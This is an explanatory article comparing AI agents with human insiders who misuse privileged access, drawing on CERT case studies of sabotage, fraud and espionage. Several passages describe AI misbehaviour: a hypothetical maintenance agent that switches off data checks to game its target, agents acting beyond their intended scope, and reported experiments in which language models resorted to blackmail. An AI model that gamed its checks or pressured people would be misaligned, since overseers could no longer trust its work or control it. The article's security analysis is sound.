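# AI agents compared with human insiders who misuse privileged access

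## What is an insider threat, and why are AI agents compared to one?

An insider threat is the possibility that someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, data or premises will use that access, intentionally or not, in a way that harms the organisation. Security specialists developed the idea for people such as employees, contractors and former staff whose accounts are still open. Since 2025, researchers and security companies have also applied it to AI agents, which are AI models that an organisation gives tools and credentials to carry out multi-step tasks.

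A company might keep its customer records in one database, with an administrator account that can read every record, change any setting and delete whole tables. It might also give the same credentials to an AI agent that runs overnight maintenance. If the customer table were deleted, the database log would show a valid login followed by a valid delete command, whether the administrator or the agent had sent it. Agents are compared with insiders because their actions can look the same in such a log. The two have little else in common, since the administrator has a salary, a career and perhaps a quarrel with a manager, while the agent has been given a written task and may be running in forty copies.

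### The official definitions

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose staff have studied insider cases since 2001. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) uses the definition CERT adopted in 2017, which describes an insider threat as the potential for an individual with present or past authorised access to critical assets to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation. Assets include people and buildings as well as data. Because the definition covers past access, a dismissed employee with a working password is still an insider.

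The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) describes how CERT widened its definition of insider threat to include unintentional harm and workplace violence. The guide keeps separate criteria for malicious and unintentional insiders. The malicious criteria cover a person who "intentionally exceeded or intentionally used" access in a manner that did damage, so the use of the access must be intentional but the damage need not be. An administrator who knowingly uses a master account to get around a slow approval step, and corrupts some records along the way, fits that wording even if they wish the company no harm.

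The US government's definitions also don't require malicious intent. President Obama's administration set up the National Insider Threat Task Force after WikiLeaks released thousands of classified documents. The Task Force's fact sheet describes a threat from someone who misuses or betrays authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly". It adds that insiders may have no malicious intent, and that an adversary may deceive them into helping unknowingly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal computer systems, uses the same two adverbs in its glossary. One version of NIST's *insider threat* entry extends the harm from national security to the operations and assets of organisations generally.

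The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the operators of critical infrastructure, uses a slightly broader definition. Its *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, and includes harm from "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts". CISA's own acting director provided an example of non-malicious risk. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the department.

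These definitions are based on authorised access and harm, and none requires intent. The maintenance agent would meet every definition except for the word each uses for the insider: CERT uses "individual", the Task Force "someone" and CISA "any person". In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out that most official frameworks use such wording, and they urge the US government to extend its insider programmes to AI models.

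The term "insider" already covers more than regular employees. Federal policy counts contract personnel as employees for this purpose, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), and CISA's examples of insiders include vendors, custodians and repair staff. A government could add AI agents to the list, which would establish who has to monitor them but not how they behave.

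Critics also complain that the category is already too broad. *Decoding Insider Threat*, a blog post from the security training organisation SANS, lists nine scenarios that people call insider threats. In one, a human-resources employee falls for a phishing email. In another, a developer accidentally leaves a flaw in a website's code and an outside attacker finds it. The post argues that if all nine count, the term covers nearly every risk an organisation has and stops being useful. AI agents fit the broad definitions because those definitions require so little, so learning that an agent qualifies as an insider tells a security team very little about what to expect from it.

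### Privileged access, and why the perimeter does not stop its misuse

Privileged access is access beyond an ordinary user's, such as an administrator's power to delete data, change settings or create accounts. Organisations have to give it to someone, because databases need repairs and new staff need logins. Privilege misuse means using legitimately granted access for a purpose the organisation did not authorise.

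Pistillo and colleagues cite the case of Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department. Childs had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied the city administrative control over parts of it. A firewall filters traffic coming into a network, so it was no obstacle to Childs, whose job was to run the network.

Organisations have historically focused on defences against outsiders, such as firewalls, intrusion detection and electronic building locks. The CERT National Insider Threat Center gives this as one reason why insiders have an advantage over outside attackers. Another is that insiders often know which rules nobody enforces and where the technical weak points are. In some cases, the malicious insider configured the security.

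Controls inside the network have a related limit. When a command reaches the database, the software checks whether the account that sent it has permission, but not what the command is for. An administrator who deletes expired records and one who destroys live records in revenge may send commands that differ only in the name of a table. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity-management company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" whether an action results from malice, a mistake or a stolen account. SailPoint sells tools for this problem, but Booth's point follows from how permissions work.

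### Agents, instances and misalignment

Most current AI agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Other software gives the model a task and tools, such as a database connection or an email account. When the model writes a command, the software runs it under whatever credentials the organisation has provided and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next command. This loop can run for hundreds of steps without a person approving each one. The credentials are often an employee's own, in which case the log may record the agent's actions under the employee's name.

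An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and record of the information it has received. A company can run many instances of the same model at once. They share any dispositions the model acquired in training, but one instance can't access another's record unless somebody builds a channel between them.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. A system pursues an outcome, in this sense, if its behaviour tends toward that outcome, whether or not it has feelings. Misalignment is different from error. An agent that misreads a table name and deletes the wrong table has made a mistake while pursuing the intended goal.

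One common form of misalignment is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal terms of a task, or of its scoring, without achieving the purpose. Suppose the company tells its maintenance agent to reduce the number of failed nightly data checks to zero. The agent could repair the faulty records, but it could reach zero faster by switching off the checks. Researchers call such a shortcut reward hacking when the system learns it in training because it earned reward, or takes it in order to get reward.

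If the agent switches off the checks, bad records accumulate unnoticed and harm the company. Nobody stole a password, and the agent need not have acted out of malice. Because the harm came through authorised access, this would be an insider incident under either CERT's or CISA's definition, except that both define an insider as a person.

### How the comparison arose

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats*. The report describes staged experiments in which language models (LLMs) in simulated company roles sometimes resorted to blackmail. Apollo Research's memorandum followed in 2026 with its argument about government systems.

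Official guidance has changed more slowly. On September 9, 2026, CISA published the first revision of its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide since 2020. Press accounts differ on how the guide covers AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* and SecureWorld, it covers AI that people use to manipulate or deceive employees. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes a wider section, with warnings that privileged insiders could poison a model's training data, alter its parameters or leak information through unapproved AI tools. In all three accounts, the insider is still a person, and AI is something that insiders or outsiders use or attack.

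SecureWorld's article treats this as a gap, and everyone it quotes on the subject is an executive at a security firm. Booth counts "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise" among insiders. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, which sells controls on privileged accounts, warned that agents with broad and lasting permissions can act beyond their intended scope without any human intending it.

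A month later, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article in the trade publication Help Net Security, reported on a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix. The respondents were on several continents, and all worked at firms with more than 1,000 employees. Of those surveyed, 78% "include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk".

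That wording is weaker than the headline. A machine identity is any account that belongs to software, and companies had these for backup scripts long before they had AI agents. A security chief who worries mainly about old scripts could therefore agree to the combined item. Including something in a definition of insider risk also falls short of calling it an insider.

At 95% of the companies surveyed, respondents linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the previous 12 months, however minor. The bar for an "incident" was probably low, since 587 of the 600 companies reported at least one insider incident. Among those 587, careless or accidental acts by employees and other trusted users made up 43% of incidents on average, deliberate abuse by the same people 29%, and AI or autonomous systems 28%. The survey sorts human incidents by intent but puts all software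 incidents in one group, so it doesn't show how many of the agents' incidents resembled accidents and how many resembled deliberate abuse.

Respondents estimated that detection takes about seven hours and response another eight. According to Security Today, CISA cites research showing that insider incidents take 81 days on average to contain. The measures are not identical, but such a wide gap suggests that the two sets of respondents had different events in mind.

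Trellix also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its security chief, David Soto, used the occasion to recommend governing agents "like the privileged identities they are" and building a security operations centre that runs on AI agents. This doesn't make the 78% figure false. It is decent evidence that large companies have started to classify software agents as an insider risk, but it doesn't show whether they are right to do so.

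### How to test the analogy

An argument by analogy infers that two things that share one property also share another, which is justified only to the extent that the second property depends on the first. An AI agent with an administrator's credentials has the same access as the administrator, so findings about human insiders that depend on access should also hold for agents. Any finding that depends on something else about people needs separate evidence that it applies to agents.

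In CERT's terms, as Gardner and colleagues define them, insider risk is the impact of an insider threat together with its likelihood. Access largely determines how much damage a single command can do. Deleting a database table, for example, does the same damage whether a person or an AI agent does it. Likelihood depends on what leads the holder of the credentials to send the command, which the credentials themselves don't show. Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. This claim is sound for impact but has not been proven for likelihood.

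The finding that perimeter defences fail against insiders also applies to AI agents, because both already hold valid credentials. CERT's remark about insiders' knowledge applies only in part. A long-serving administrator has learned the organisation's weak points over years, while a new instance of an agent may start with only its task and whatever documents it can open, though it can read those quickly.

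CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) describes malicious insider activity as rarely spontaneous, with six stages that begin with "Grievance and Ideation". The advice to watch for resentful employees follows from this and depends on motive. An AI agent may have the same credentials as an employee, but that is no reason to expect it to have a grievance, or to assume it is safe without one. Experiments and incident records on agents are needed to show whether they do harmful things for other reasons.

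Practical advice often mixes measures that apply to AI agents with measures that only apply to people. Security Today reports that, for involuntary departures, CISA recommends removing the person's physical and remote access, recovering equipment and preventing unescorted visits to the building afterwards. A company retiring its maintenance agent should certainly revoke the database credentials for every instance that holds them, but the agent has no equipment to return and can't visit the building.

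## What did the CERT case studies find about people who misused privileged access?

The advice to watch for resentful employees comes largely from the Insider Threat Study, which the US Secret Service and CERT began in 2002. Their researchers examined 149 US incidents that took place between 1996 and 2002, in sectors such as banking, telecommunications and government. The Secret Service supplied behavioural specialists from a centre that had earlier studied people who threatened public officials or schoolchildren, and CERT supplied computer security specialists.

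The project produced four reports, all with the main title *Insider Threat Study*. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 cases of sabotage across all sectors, and most of what follows on motive comes from those cases. The other three each covered one sector, with 23 incidents in banking and finance (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), 52 in information technology and telecommunications (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008), and 36 in government (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues, 2008). These numbers add up to 160 rather than 149 because an act of sabotage at a telecommunications company, for example, could appear in both the sabotage report and the sector report. When two of the reports agree, it is partly because they include some of the same cases.

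### Where the cases came from

The study covered only current or former employees and contractors who had intentionally exceeded or misused their access. CERT studied unintentional insiders later.

The researchers found cases by searching news archives, court databases and Secret Service files. For each case, they started from the damage and worked backwards to when the insider first had the idea. They used investigative reports and court records to answer several hundred questions about the person, the organisation and the technical methods. For the sabotage report, they also interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 law enforcement agencies or prosecutors' offices, but only one of the saboteurs. Most of the evidence about the saboteurs' motives therefore comes from documents and from people who had employed, investigated or prosecuted them. The files were often incomplete, so each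 percentage covers only the cases for which the researchers could answer the relevant question.

### What the saboteurs had in common

Keeney and colleagues counted a case as sabotage only if the insider's main goal was to harm the organisation or a particular person. They excluded insiders who mainly wanted money or information, so revenge was bound to be more common in their sample than among malicious insiders in general.

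Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the incidents. About 85% of the insiders held a grievance beforehand, nearly always about work. In 92% of cases, a specific event or series of events triggered the attack. The most common trigger was losing their job (47%), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%).

Of the saboteurs, 86% held technical jobs, and 38% were system administrators. They were between 17 and 60 years old, and 96% were men. Keeney and colleagues concluded that there is no demographic profile of a malicious insider and that employers should look at behaviour instead.

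Before the incident, 80% of the insiders had drawn someone's attention by conduct such as lateness, absence, arguments with coworkers or poor work. Insiders planned the attack in 62% of cases, and in 31% someone else, usually a coworker, knew something about the plan or the attack. In 20% of cases the insider threatened harm outright, but only one insider made the threat directly to the target.

One of these insiders, a network manager, had installed a webcam in the computer room so that he could watch his staff from home. His coworkers attributed most of his conduct to his being an average "weird tech guy", and they feared losing their jobs if they complained. After the company fired him and stopped payment on his severance cheque, he phoned a former coworker and described the secret ways into the network that he would use to take it down. He then took it down, which stopped the company's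 interstate and foreign business for two and a half days. The coworker did not tell the company's managers about the threat until a conference call with the researchers.

A few saboteurs don't fit the pattern. Keeney and colleagues describe a well-respected employee who was missing his deadlines and hid this by reformatting disks and cutting cables on the servers that ran his project's tests. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) describes a man at an organisation that supplied callers' addresses to the emergency services. He used a contractor's badge to enter the operations centre at night, deleted the database and stole the backup tapes. He was about to get a new supervisor and hoped to impress them by fixing the failure. Both men did damage to look good, which is closer to specification gaming than to revenge, so a search for resentful staff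 would probably have missed them.

### How people without authorised access got in

When employers hired these saboteurs, they gave 57% of them system administrator access and 33% another kind of privileged access. By the time of the attack, 43% still had authorised access to the system. Another 26% had left but could still log in because nobody had disabled their accounts. The remaining 31% found another way in after their employer disabled their access.

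The most common method was to use someone else's username and password, which a third of the saboteurs did. A further method, used by 20%, was a backdoor account, meaning one they had secretly created. Others used passwords that a whole team shared. Only 30% attacked under their own names. In the 26 cases with information on shared accounts, 65% of the organisations had not changed the shared passwords when an employee left.

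While still employed, the network manager with the webcam had also created remote-access accounts in the names of his supervisor, the chief financial officer and the vice president of sales, without telling them. The company brought in a security firm to make sure he was locked out, but according to Band and colleagues, the firm overlooked one server. Two weeks after his dismissal, he used the accounts to reach that server and delete crucial files.

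Other insiders used simpler methods. One software engineer had logged in from home a few days before his company fired him. The company blocked new connections but left the existing one open, and he went home and used it to delete manufacturing files. Another man's access card no longer opened the door of the building where he had worked on a cancer research project. An employee assumed the card was faulty and let him in, and he deleted 18 months of data.

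Fewer than half of these attacks were therefore misuse of privileged access at the time they happened. In the rest, the person relied on a working password, a secret account or knowledge of a weak spot left over from earlier privileges. This finding depends on access rather than psychology, so it also applies to AI agents.

### The causal model of sabotage

*The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) models how one event led to the next, using the 30 sabotage cases whose files had enough detail. It uses system dynamics, a method that represents a problem as variables that raise or lower one another. A chain of influences that leads back to where it began is called a feedback loop. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, while a balancing loop counteracts it, as a thermostat does.

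The model begins with an employee coming to expect something from the job, such as control over the network or freedom to store personal files on it. If management is lax, he gets it and then expects more, in a reinforcing loop. Personal predispositions affect how fast this happens. Moore and colleagues use that term for characteristics historically linked to malicious insider behaviour, such as addiction, a record of breaking rules or serious conflicts with other people.

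Then the employee loses the freedom or recognition. He might miss a promotion, get a smaller bonus than usual, or have a new supervisor who suddenly enforces the rules. Moore and colleagues call this the precipitating event. The gap between what the employee expected and what he now has makes him disgruntled.

Disgruntlement first shows in behavioural precursors, such as quarrels, absences or a sudden drop in the quality of work. If managers notice, they may respond with sanctions, such as a reprimand, a demotion or restricted system privileges. Sanctions sometimes reduce the bad behaviour, but in other cases they give the employee a new grievance, the behaviour gets worse and further sanctions follow. Moore and colleagues think the outcome depends largely on the employee's predispositions.

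As the employee grows more disgruntled, technical precursors to an attack appear. He might sabotage the backups, install a password-cracking program or create a backdoor account. Many of these steps give him an unknown access path, the model's term for a route to a critical system that management doesn't know he has. The more of these paths he has, the better he can hide his activity, which may encourage him to go further.

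Unknown paths can also arise without bad intent. For example, a manager might give a programmer the administrator password during a busy month, keep no record of doing so, and later leave the company. The programmer still knows the password, but nobody else at the company knows that he does.

Organisations can get caught in a reinforcing loop that Moore and colleagues call the trust trap. Managers who trust their staff let monitoring lapse. With less monitoring, they discover fewer precursors of misuse, so the risk looks lower and their trust increases, even as the actual risk may be rising.

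Dismissal or demotion was the final trigger in many of the cases. If the organisation has lost track of the employee's access paths by then, it can't close them before telling him. Moore and colleagues warn that it may then be too late to dismiss him without fear of retaliation.

All of the insiders in the 30 cases had unmet expectations, and 97% had experienced at least one stressful event. Supervisors or coworkers had noticed concerning behaviour in 97% of cases. The organisation missed technical precursors in 87% of cases, and 75% of the insiders created access paths that it did not know about.

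Sanctions could plausibly make matters worse, but these figures don't establish that they do. Employees who are already angry break more rules and so receive more sanctions. Sanctions would therefore often precede sabotage even if they never caused any. Band and colleagues asked for new data on this point because they thought that punishing a rule violation might anger an insider and that ignoring it might embolden him.

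### One case, step by step

The costliest case that Band and colleagues describe took place at a manufacturing firm. Keeney and colleagues evidently open their report with the same case. A system administrator had created the firm's original network, had worked there for many years and was on good terms with the owner. In the model's terms, he had every reason to expect to keep controlling the network.

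The company then began a major expansion and chose employees with more technical expertise to lead the work on its networks. He had also clashed with colleagues and had physically confronted a female coworker. Management demoted and transferred him, and he then worked for a man he had once supervised. The confrontation was a behavioural precursor. The demotion was a sanction, but it also lowered his standing, so it could deepen the disgruntlement it was meant to control.

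His new supervisor tried to dismiss him, but the owners overruled the decision. He moved the company's critical manufacturing programs onto a single server despite the supervisor's objections. Nobody monitored his technical activity. Band and colleagues attribute this to his long service and his friendship with senior managers, which makes it an example of the trust trap.

Weeks before his dismissal, he expected to be fired and wrote a logic bomb, which is hidden code that does damage at a set time or when a set event occurs. He tested it three times on the company's system after working hours and set it to run three weeks later. Shortly before the company fired him, he intimidated a human-resources employee into handing over the only backup tapes, even though the employee knew about the coming dismissal.

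The code ran after he had left and deleted the programs. The company never recovered them, put its losses at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. The logic bomb served as an unknown access path because it let him act inside the network after the company had closed his accounts.

Each part of the model has a counterpart in this story. That is to be expected, because the model's builders used this case and others like it to construct it. Moore and colleagues say that they validated their observations against data from the Insider Threat Study, the source of the 30 cases. Testing the model would require cases that played no part in building it.

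### How fraud, theft and espionage differ

The findings differ when a sample includes insiders who wanted money or information. Of the 52 incidents in the telecommunications report, 30 involved sabotage, sometimes together with theft, and the other 22 were theft of intellectual property, fraud or both.

| | Sabotage in all sectors (Keeney and colleagues) | All incident types in IT and telecommunications (Kowalski and colleagues) |
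|---|---|---|
| A specific event or series of events triggered the act | 92% | 73% |
| Revenge was at least part of the motive | 84% | 56% |
| Insider held a grievance beforehand | 85% | 56% |
| Others saw the insider as disgruntled | 57% | 32% |
| Insider drew attention for concerning behaviour | 80% | 55% |
| Insider planned the act in advance | 62% | 76% |

Sabotage cases make up more than half of the right-hand column, so the rates of revenge and grievance for theft and fraud alone are probably even lower. Planning shows the opposite pattern, as one would expect of people seeking a profit.

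Fraud was the most common type of incident in government, accounting for 21 of the 36 cases. In one, an employee at a government agency spent 18 months reducing or cancelling customers' bills in return for fees. He didn't need a grievance to do this, but he did need to keep his job. He had limited authority to cancel bills, and he used a supervisor's password to exceed it while the supervisor was on sick leave. After a promotion took him away from the billing computers, he recruited a former colleague to continue the scheme. It cost the agency more than $3 million before a quality check found 32 unexplained changes.

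Insiders who commit fraud are more likely than saboteurs to have valid access. The website Password Research quotes the 2004 banking report as finding that the insiders were authorised users with active accounts in 78% of incidents. By comparison, 43% of saboteurs had authorised access. In 43% of the banking cases, the insider used their own login.

Insiders who steal intellectual property often do so shortly before a planned departure. Kowalski and colleagues describe a sales representative who had accepted a job elsewhere but told his supervisor that he had turned it down. Over the following month he forwarded more than 100 confidential emails to his home computer, then resigned.

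CERT found information theft harder to model than sabotage. In a book chapter excerpted by InformIT, CERT's researchers report one distinct pattern in almost every sabotage case but two overlapping patterns in theft cases. The "Entitled Independent" acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. The "Ambitious Leader" recruits other insiders for some larger purpose. The theft cases were split about equally between the two.

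CERT compared sabotage most closely with espionage. Band and colleagues compared the 30 sabotage cases with nine espionage cases that the Defense Personnel Security Research Center, a US military research body, had chosen because the spies used computers. They concluded that the two crimes are "variations on the same aberrant behavior". In both groups, they found personal predispositions, concerning behaviour, rule violations that the organisation missed or ignored, and weak access controls.

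But the case studies also report large differences between saboteurs and spies. Sabotage was usually a single event, often after the insider had left, while espionage went on for long periods and depended on the spy keeping the job. Spies mostly used access their employers knew about, whereas saboteurs tended to use access paths that management had forgotten or never known about. Money and foreign handlers played a large part in some of the espionage cases, but an outside party was actively involved in only one of the sabotage cases. Stressful events preceded the act for all but one saboteur, but for only six of the nine spies.

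Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow for more than 15 years, hardly needed to break in because he had complete access to the bureau's case database. He passed on over 6,000 pages of classified documents and received $1.4 million for them. He also searched the database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. The database recorded every search, but nobody reviewed the records until he came under suspicion.

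The case for a common pattern in sabotage and espionage is weaker than Band and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They made a single model fit both crimes partly by describing them in more abstract terms than either separate model used. A sufficiently abstract description, such as "personal needs lead to harmful actions", would fit most deliberate wrongdoing. They also present the two separate models as independent, but the espionage group included CERT staff and formed after much of the sabotage model already existed.

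### The critical-path model

Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist who worked on the CERT models, had developed a related account from ten detailed cases of insiders in critical industries. He and Laura Sellers later presented it as the critical-path model. In this model, a person with certain personal predispositions comes under personal or professional stress and starts to show concerning behaviour, and managers then either fail to act or respond in a way that makes things worse.

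A case from Band and colleagues contains all four. A government facility employed a 20-year-old webmaster who had lied on his security questionnaire, had a drug-related arrest record and had lost an earlier job for misconduct. He arrived late to work, made racial and sexual remarks and quarrelled with his supervisor, who took no formal action for a month. Managers then threatened to dismiss him, confined him to one isolated server and reduced his remote access.

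After another dispute, the supervisor drafted the insider's dismissal letter and, without telling him, emailed it to the project manager. The insider broke into the supervisor's computer, found the letter, planted a logic bomb on the network and made it look like the supervisor's work. The project manager believed the insider was trying to frighten the facility into keeping him, since he could have taken the system down that evening. If so, he was bargaining for his job as much as taking revenge.

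The fourth element is the only one that concerns the organisation rather than the individual, and it is the part of the model that employers can act on. *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, a white paper from a security vendor, divides poor responses into missing the problem, under-responding and over-responding. In nine cases of disgruntled insiders that Shaw studied, the first signs appeared between one and 48 months before the attack, so there was sometimes plenty of time to respond.

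The critical path and the CERT model agree on almost everything, but they aren't independent findings, because Shaw co-wrote the comparison with espionage, and Moore and colleagues thank him for his work on their model.

### What the cases cannot show

The study covers only cases that had come to light. Prosecutors had charged 90% of the saboteurs, and 83% of those charged pleaded guilty or lost at trial. The study leaves out saboteurs whom nobody identified and those whose employers dealt with them quietly. Band and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which 72% of the organisations that had suffered insider attacks said they had handled at least one without taking legal action or involving the police.

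Incomplete records narrowed the sample further. Moore and colleagues dropped 19 of the 49 sabotage cases for lack of detail. For the government report, the researchers identified 53 cases and excluded 17, because the culprit was not an insider or because they could find no information. A file is likely to be fuller when there was a trial or when colleagues had a lot to say about the person, so the remaining cases may overrepresent people whose behaviour stood out.

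The biggest gap in the case studies is that they have no comparison group. Other people saw 57% of the saboteurs as disgruntled, but nobody measured how many administrators who never sabotaged anything were disgruntled.

The study's 57% could arise whether or not disgruntled administrators are more likely to commit sabotage. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 administrators commit sabotage, and 57 of those 100 are disgruntled. If 10,000 of the 100,000 are disgruntled, the rate of sabotage is about 0.57% among them and 0.05% among the rest. Disgruntled administrators are then roughly twelve times as likely to commit sabotage, although more than 99% of them do not. If 57,000 are disgruntled, the rate is 0.1% in both groups, and knowing that an administrator is disgruntled does not help an employer predict sabotage.

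Resentment at work is widespread. Band and colleagues discuss research by Dupré and Barling, which found that employees quite commonly feel victimised by a supervisor, that those who do often want revenge, and that fear of the consequences keeps most of them from taking it. The precursors in the CERT model, which include poor hygiene, mood swings, lateness and breaches of the dress code, are at least as common. Someone who already knows that an employee destroyed a database will usually find a few of these precursors by searching the employee's personnel file for them.

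CERT also stated some of the figures more firmly when it repeated them. In 2006, Band and colleagues wrote that they had data on personal predispositions for only 60% of the sabotage cases, and that all of the saboteurs in those cases showed such predispositions. Two years later, Moore and colleagues attributed predispositions to all of the insiders in their 30 cases without that qualification. They also reported that 92% of saboteurs attacked after a negative event at work, but the 2005 figure covers triggering events of any kind.

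CERT's researchers were otherwise open about these limits. Keeney and colleagues wrote that their cases "may or may not be representative" of those that never reached the media, the courts or the Secret Service. Kowalski and colleagues added that under-reporting made it hard to know what share of all incidents they had seen. Moore and colleagues wrote that nobody can generalise from such case comparisons "with any degree of confidence". They also said that their proposed countermeasures rest on expert opinion, because the case files rarely showed whether one had worked.

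These limits weaken the study's findings about who is likely to misuse access much more than its findings about how insiders got in. The logs of a single case are enough to show that an administrator can destroy data through an account the company forgot to close, but showing that disgruntled employees are especially likely to commit sabotage requires a comparison group.

CERT's later work mostly extended the range of cases. By 2008 its library held over 250, and its researchers were collecting incidents from after 2002. In 2011 they published a separate model of theft, *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*. CERT also used the case work in its guides to recommended practice. A larger library makes rare patterns easier to see, but it still leaves out people who were angry and did nothing, because it contains only known incidents.

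Band and colleagues had already proposed turning the warning signs into a checklist and applying it to the personnel records of an ordinary workforce, including people with no history of trouble, to find out how often the signs appear without harm following. They also wanted to follow employees forward in time instead of working back from the damage. Moore and colleagues expected such forward-looking studies to remain difficult, because insider attacks are so rare that researchers would have to follow a very large number of employees to observe even a few.

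## What kinds of insider do researchers distinguish?

The Insider Threat Study covered only deliberate misuse, so it left out employees who email a file to the wrong address or give a password to a convincing caller. Researchers who wanted to cover everyone with access had to sort insiders into kinds. In *VISTA*, Renaud, Warkentin and colleagues (2023) found 102 papers from 2013 onwards that classified insiders or listed types of them.

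### The common division

One common division separates careless, malicious and compromised insiders. A careless insider causes harm by mistake or inattention, without intending to break a rule. A malicious insider intends to cause harm or to gain at the organisation's expense. Malicious insiders include disgruntled insiders, who act on a grievance and account for most of CERT's sabotage cases, and people who seek money, such as a clerk who sells customer records. A compromised insider is someone whose access an outsider controls through stolen credentials or deception.

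The division is useful because the kinds need different remedies. Renaud and colleagues point out that better training helps when people don't know how to protect data, but is unlikely to sway someone who means harm. The obvious remedy for a stolen password is a stronger login check.

Other lists use different categories. Georgia Highlands College's *Types of Insider Threats*, a page for the college's staff, lists malicious, negligent and accidental insiders. It separates carelessness from honest mistakes but does not include compromised insiders. *The CERT® Guide to Insider Threats* sorts by crime, into theft, sabotage and fraud. This helps people who design controls, because thieves and saboteurs do different things on a network, but it leaves out accidents.

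Intel's *A Field Guide to Insider Threat* (2015) uses characters to describe insiders, such as the "Spy", who might impersonate a coworker electronically to access her files. Intel chose these caricatures because staff find them easier to understand than technical descriptions. But each character combines an intention, a method and a beneficiary, and a real employee may match only one or two of the three.

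### Unintentional insiders

In 2013, CERT turned to insiders who cause harm by accident, in what it called a foundational study. *Unintentional Insider Threat*, by Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, reports the results. It defines an unintentional insider as one who, "through action or inaction without malicious intent", unwittingly causes harm or makes serious harm later substantially more likely. The harm can be to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's resources, meaning that the wrong people see them, something alters them, or the right people can't use them.

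The definition includes inaction and future harm, so it covers an administrator who never installs a security update, even if no attacker has noticed the omission yet.

The researchers collected cases from public sources and CERT's own database, but only 35 had enough detail to analyse. They sorted these into four categories:

- Accidental disclosure (49%), in which someone posts sensitive information on a public website or sends it to the wrong person.
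- Portable equipment (28%), such as a laptop or memory stick that someone loses or discards, or that a thief takes.
- Malicious code (17%), in which an outsider gets into a system by deceiving an employee, for example with a phishing email or a planted USB drive.
- Physical records (6%), meaning lost, discarded or stolen paper.

Greitzer and colleagues call these results preliminary. Six per cent of 35 is two cases, so a few new incidents could change the proportions considerably.

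These categories describe how the information got out and reveal little about the employee's state of mind. The people in the malicious-code cases would be compromised insiders in the common division, but CERT counts them as unintentional, along with those who lose laptops, because neither group meant any harm. Greitzer and colleagues also trace both kinds of error to conditions such as time pressure, fatigue and confusing security software. They cite research in which people with heavy email loads were more likely to respond to phishing messages. CERT later examined phishing and malware incidents separately in the Software Engineering Institute's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014).

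In an example from Greitzer and colleagues, a guard fails to check every badge and lets in someone who sets the building on fire. They class the guard as an unintentional insider because the guard did not want a fire, and they define malicious intent as requiring an intention to cause harm. The word "unintentional" fits badly here, since the guard knew the rule and broke it.

This category overlaps with CERT's criteria for malicious insiders, which don't require the damage to be intentional. An administrator who corrupts records while getting around a slow approval step fits both descriptions.

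### Breaking rules to get work done

The guard and the administrator fit better in a separate category, deliberate non-malicious violation, which means knowingly breaking a rule without wishing harm, usually to get work done. Guo, Yuan and colleagues used the similar term "nonmalicious security violations" in the title of a 2011 paper.

Willison and Warkentin (2013), in *Beyond deterrence*, place insiders' rule-breaking on a continuum. At one end is passive, non-volitional noncompliance, in which someone breaks a rule without choosing to, for example by forgetting a step in a procedure. In the middle is volitional but non-malicious noncompliance, as when an employee knows they should log off before leaving their desk and doesn't bother. At the other end is intentional, malicious abuse, such as sabotage or data theft.

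The continuum combines two properties, choice and malice, in a single line. This works reasonably well because nobody can be malicious by accident. But it leaves out who benefits, so it can't distinguish an employee who breaks a rule to go home early from one who breaks it to meet a customer's deadline.

Willison and Warkentin argued that academic research had until then largely studied noncompliance that resulted from poor training, low motivation, weak commitment or oversight, and that it needed to pay more attention to intentional abuse. CERT had moved in the opposite direction, from sabotage towards accidents. Willison and Warkentin also draw on a distinction from criminology between expressive crimes, which vent an emotion such as anger (sabotage by a disgruntled insider, for example), and instrumental crimes, which are a means to something else, such as money (fraud, for example).

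The best evidence here on how often people break security rules for the sake of their work comes from a diary study. In *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, Posey and Shoss (2022) describe asking more than 330 remote employees in a wide range of industries to report their daily stress and whether they had followed security policies over ten workdays. They also interviewed 36 professionals whom the COVID-19 pandemic had forced to work from home.

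Over the ten days, 67% of participants failed to follow the policies fully at least once, and the average rate was one failure in every 20 job tasks. When employees knew they were breaking a rule, they gave one of three reasons in 85% of cases: to do their job better, to get something they needed, or to help others get their work done. They reported a wish to cause harm in only 3% of cases. About 18% of violations were meant to help a coworker.

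Employees were also more likely to knowingly break rules on days when they felt more stressed. Some of this stress came from the security policies themselves. They broke more rules when they worried that following them would slow their work, or when the policies made them feel constantly watched.

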